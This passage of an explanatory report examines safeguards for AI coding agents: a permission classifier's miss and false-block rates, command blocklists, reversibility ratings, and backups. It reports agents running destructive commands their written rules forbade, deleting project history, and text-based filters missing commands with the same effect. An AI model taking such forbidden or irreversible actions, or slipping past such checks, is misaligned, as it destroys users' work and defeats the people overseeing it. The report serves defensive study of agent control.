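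In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, so a better estimate of risk would not have prevented these misses. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a classifier with these error rates would miss about 17 dangerous actions in every 100,000 and block about 400 harmless ones. The needless blocks do little damage, because Claude usually finds another way to continue.

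In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. But those commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how well it catches routine-looking ones. On YoloFS-Ext, where the commands look routine, auto mode blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks. Wu and colleagues ran it with other companies' models as the agent and the classifier, so Anthropic's own version might do better, though it would still have only the text to go on. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

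### Fixed rules for irreversible actions

A fixed rule can block certain types of action even when the agent thinks they are safe. But the program that runs the agent has to enforce the rule, because the agent may not follow written instructions. Crane's written rules forbade destructive commands, and the agent ran one anyway. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 56 of them the model had failed to follow the user's instructions.

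Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules and put three of the agents in situations that tempted them to cross a limit. In 90 steps where a separate program enforced the limits, agents tried to cross them five times, and the program blocked every attempt. Attempts were too rare to show whether the written rules affected them. But the file lowered one agent's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, largely because two of the rules conflicted and the agent followed the one that didn't fit the task.

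OpenDev, a coding agent that Bui (2026) describes in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, blocks certain commands regardless of user settings, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. Rules like these check the text of a command, so they would miss the dangerous Makefile and can miss a different command that does the same damage as a blocked one. In 52 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a filter failed because it checked the command rather than its effect.

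*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes by how fully they can be undone, and treats any unrecognised action as irreversible. Someone still has to assign the classes, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with AI help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a class harder to undo. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

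The rules would also interrupt a lot of harmless work. In records of 1,209 harmless runs, they would have triggered 1,904 approval prompts, or about 1.6 per run. If users approve these prompts out of habit, the rules will protect them less than they seem to.

### Backups

A backup can help even if nobody foresaw the danger. Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection where the outcome is known, the harm was easy to repair in 31% and took substantial effort to repair in 29%. In the other 40%, users permanently lost some or all of what was damaged, or a secret had leaked. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so this last share may be lower in ordinary use.

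Many programmers rely on Git, which records the history of a project's files. Git covers only the files the programmer chose to track, and 42% of the harm in the reports reached beyond the project. An agent can also delete the history, as the clean-up command does in Wu and colleagues' example. A backup is safer if the agent can't change it.

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for undoing an action completely. Someone must have saved the full earlier state, the person or agent restoring it must have the authority to do so, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

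Restoring a file from a backup can also do damage, because it erases any edits a colleague made after the agent's. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, merging the versions preserved later edits to separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve overlapping edits.

Restoring a backup does not recall a sent email. *Task-State Governance* (2026) suggests compensating for some errors, for example by sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message. *Parallax* (2026) therefore recommends human approval before irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

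Backups can make those approvals more useful by reducing the number of other prompts. When a mistake is easy to reverse, the possible loss is smaller, so fewer checks are worth making. YoloFS lets agents change files inside the project without asking, because the user can still reject the changes at the end. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. It completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it.
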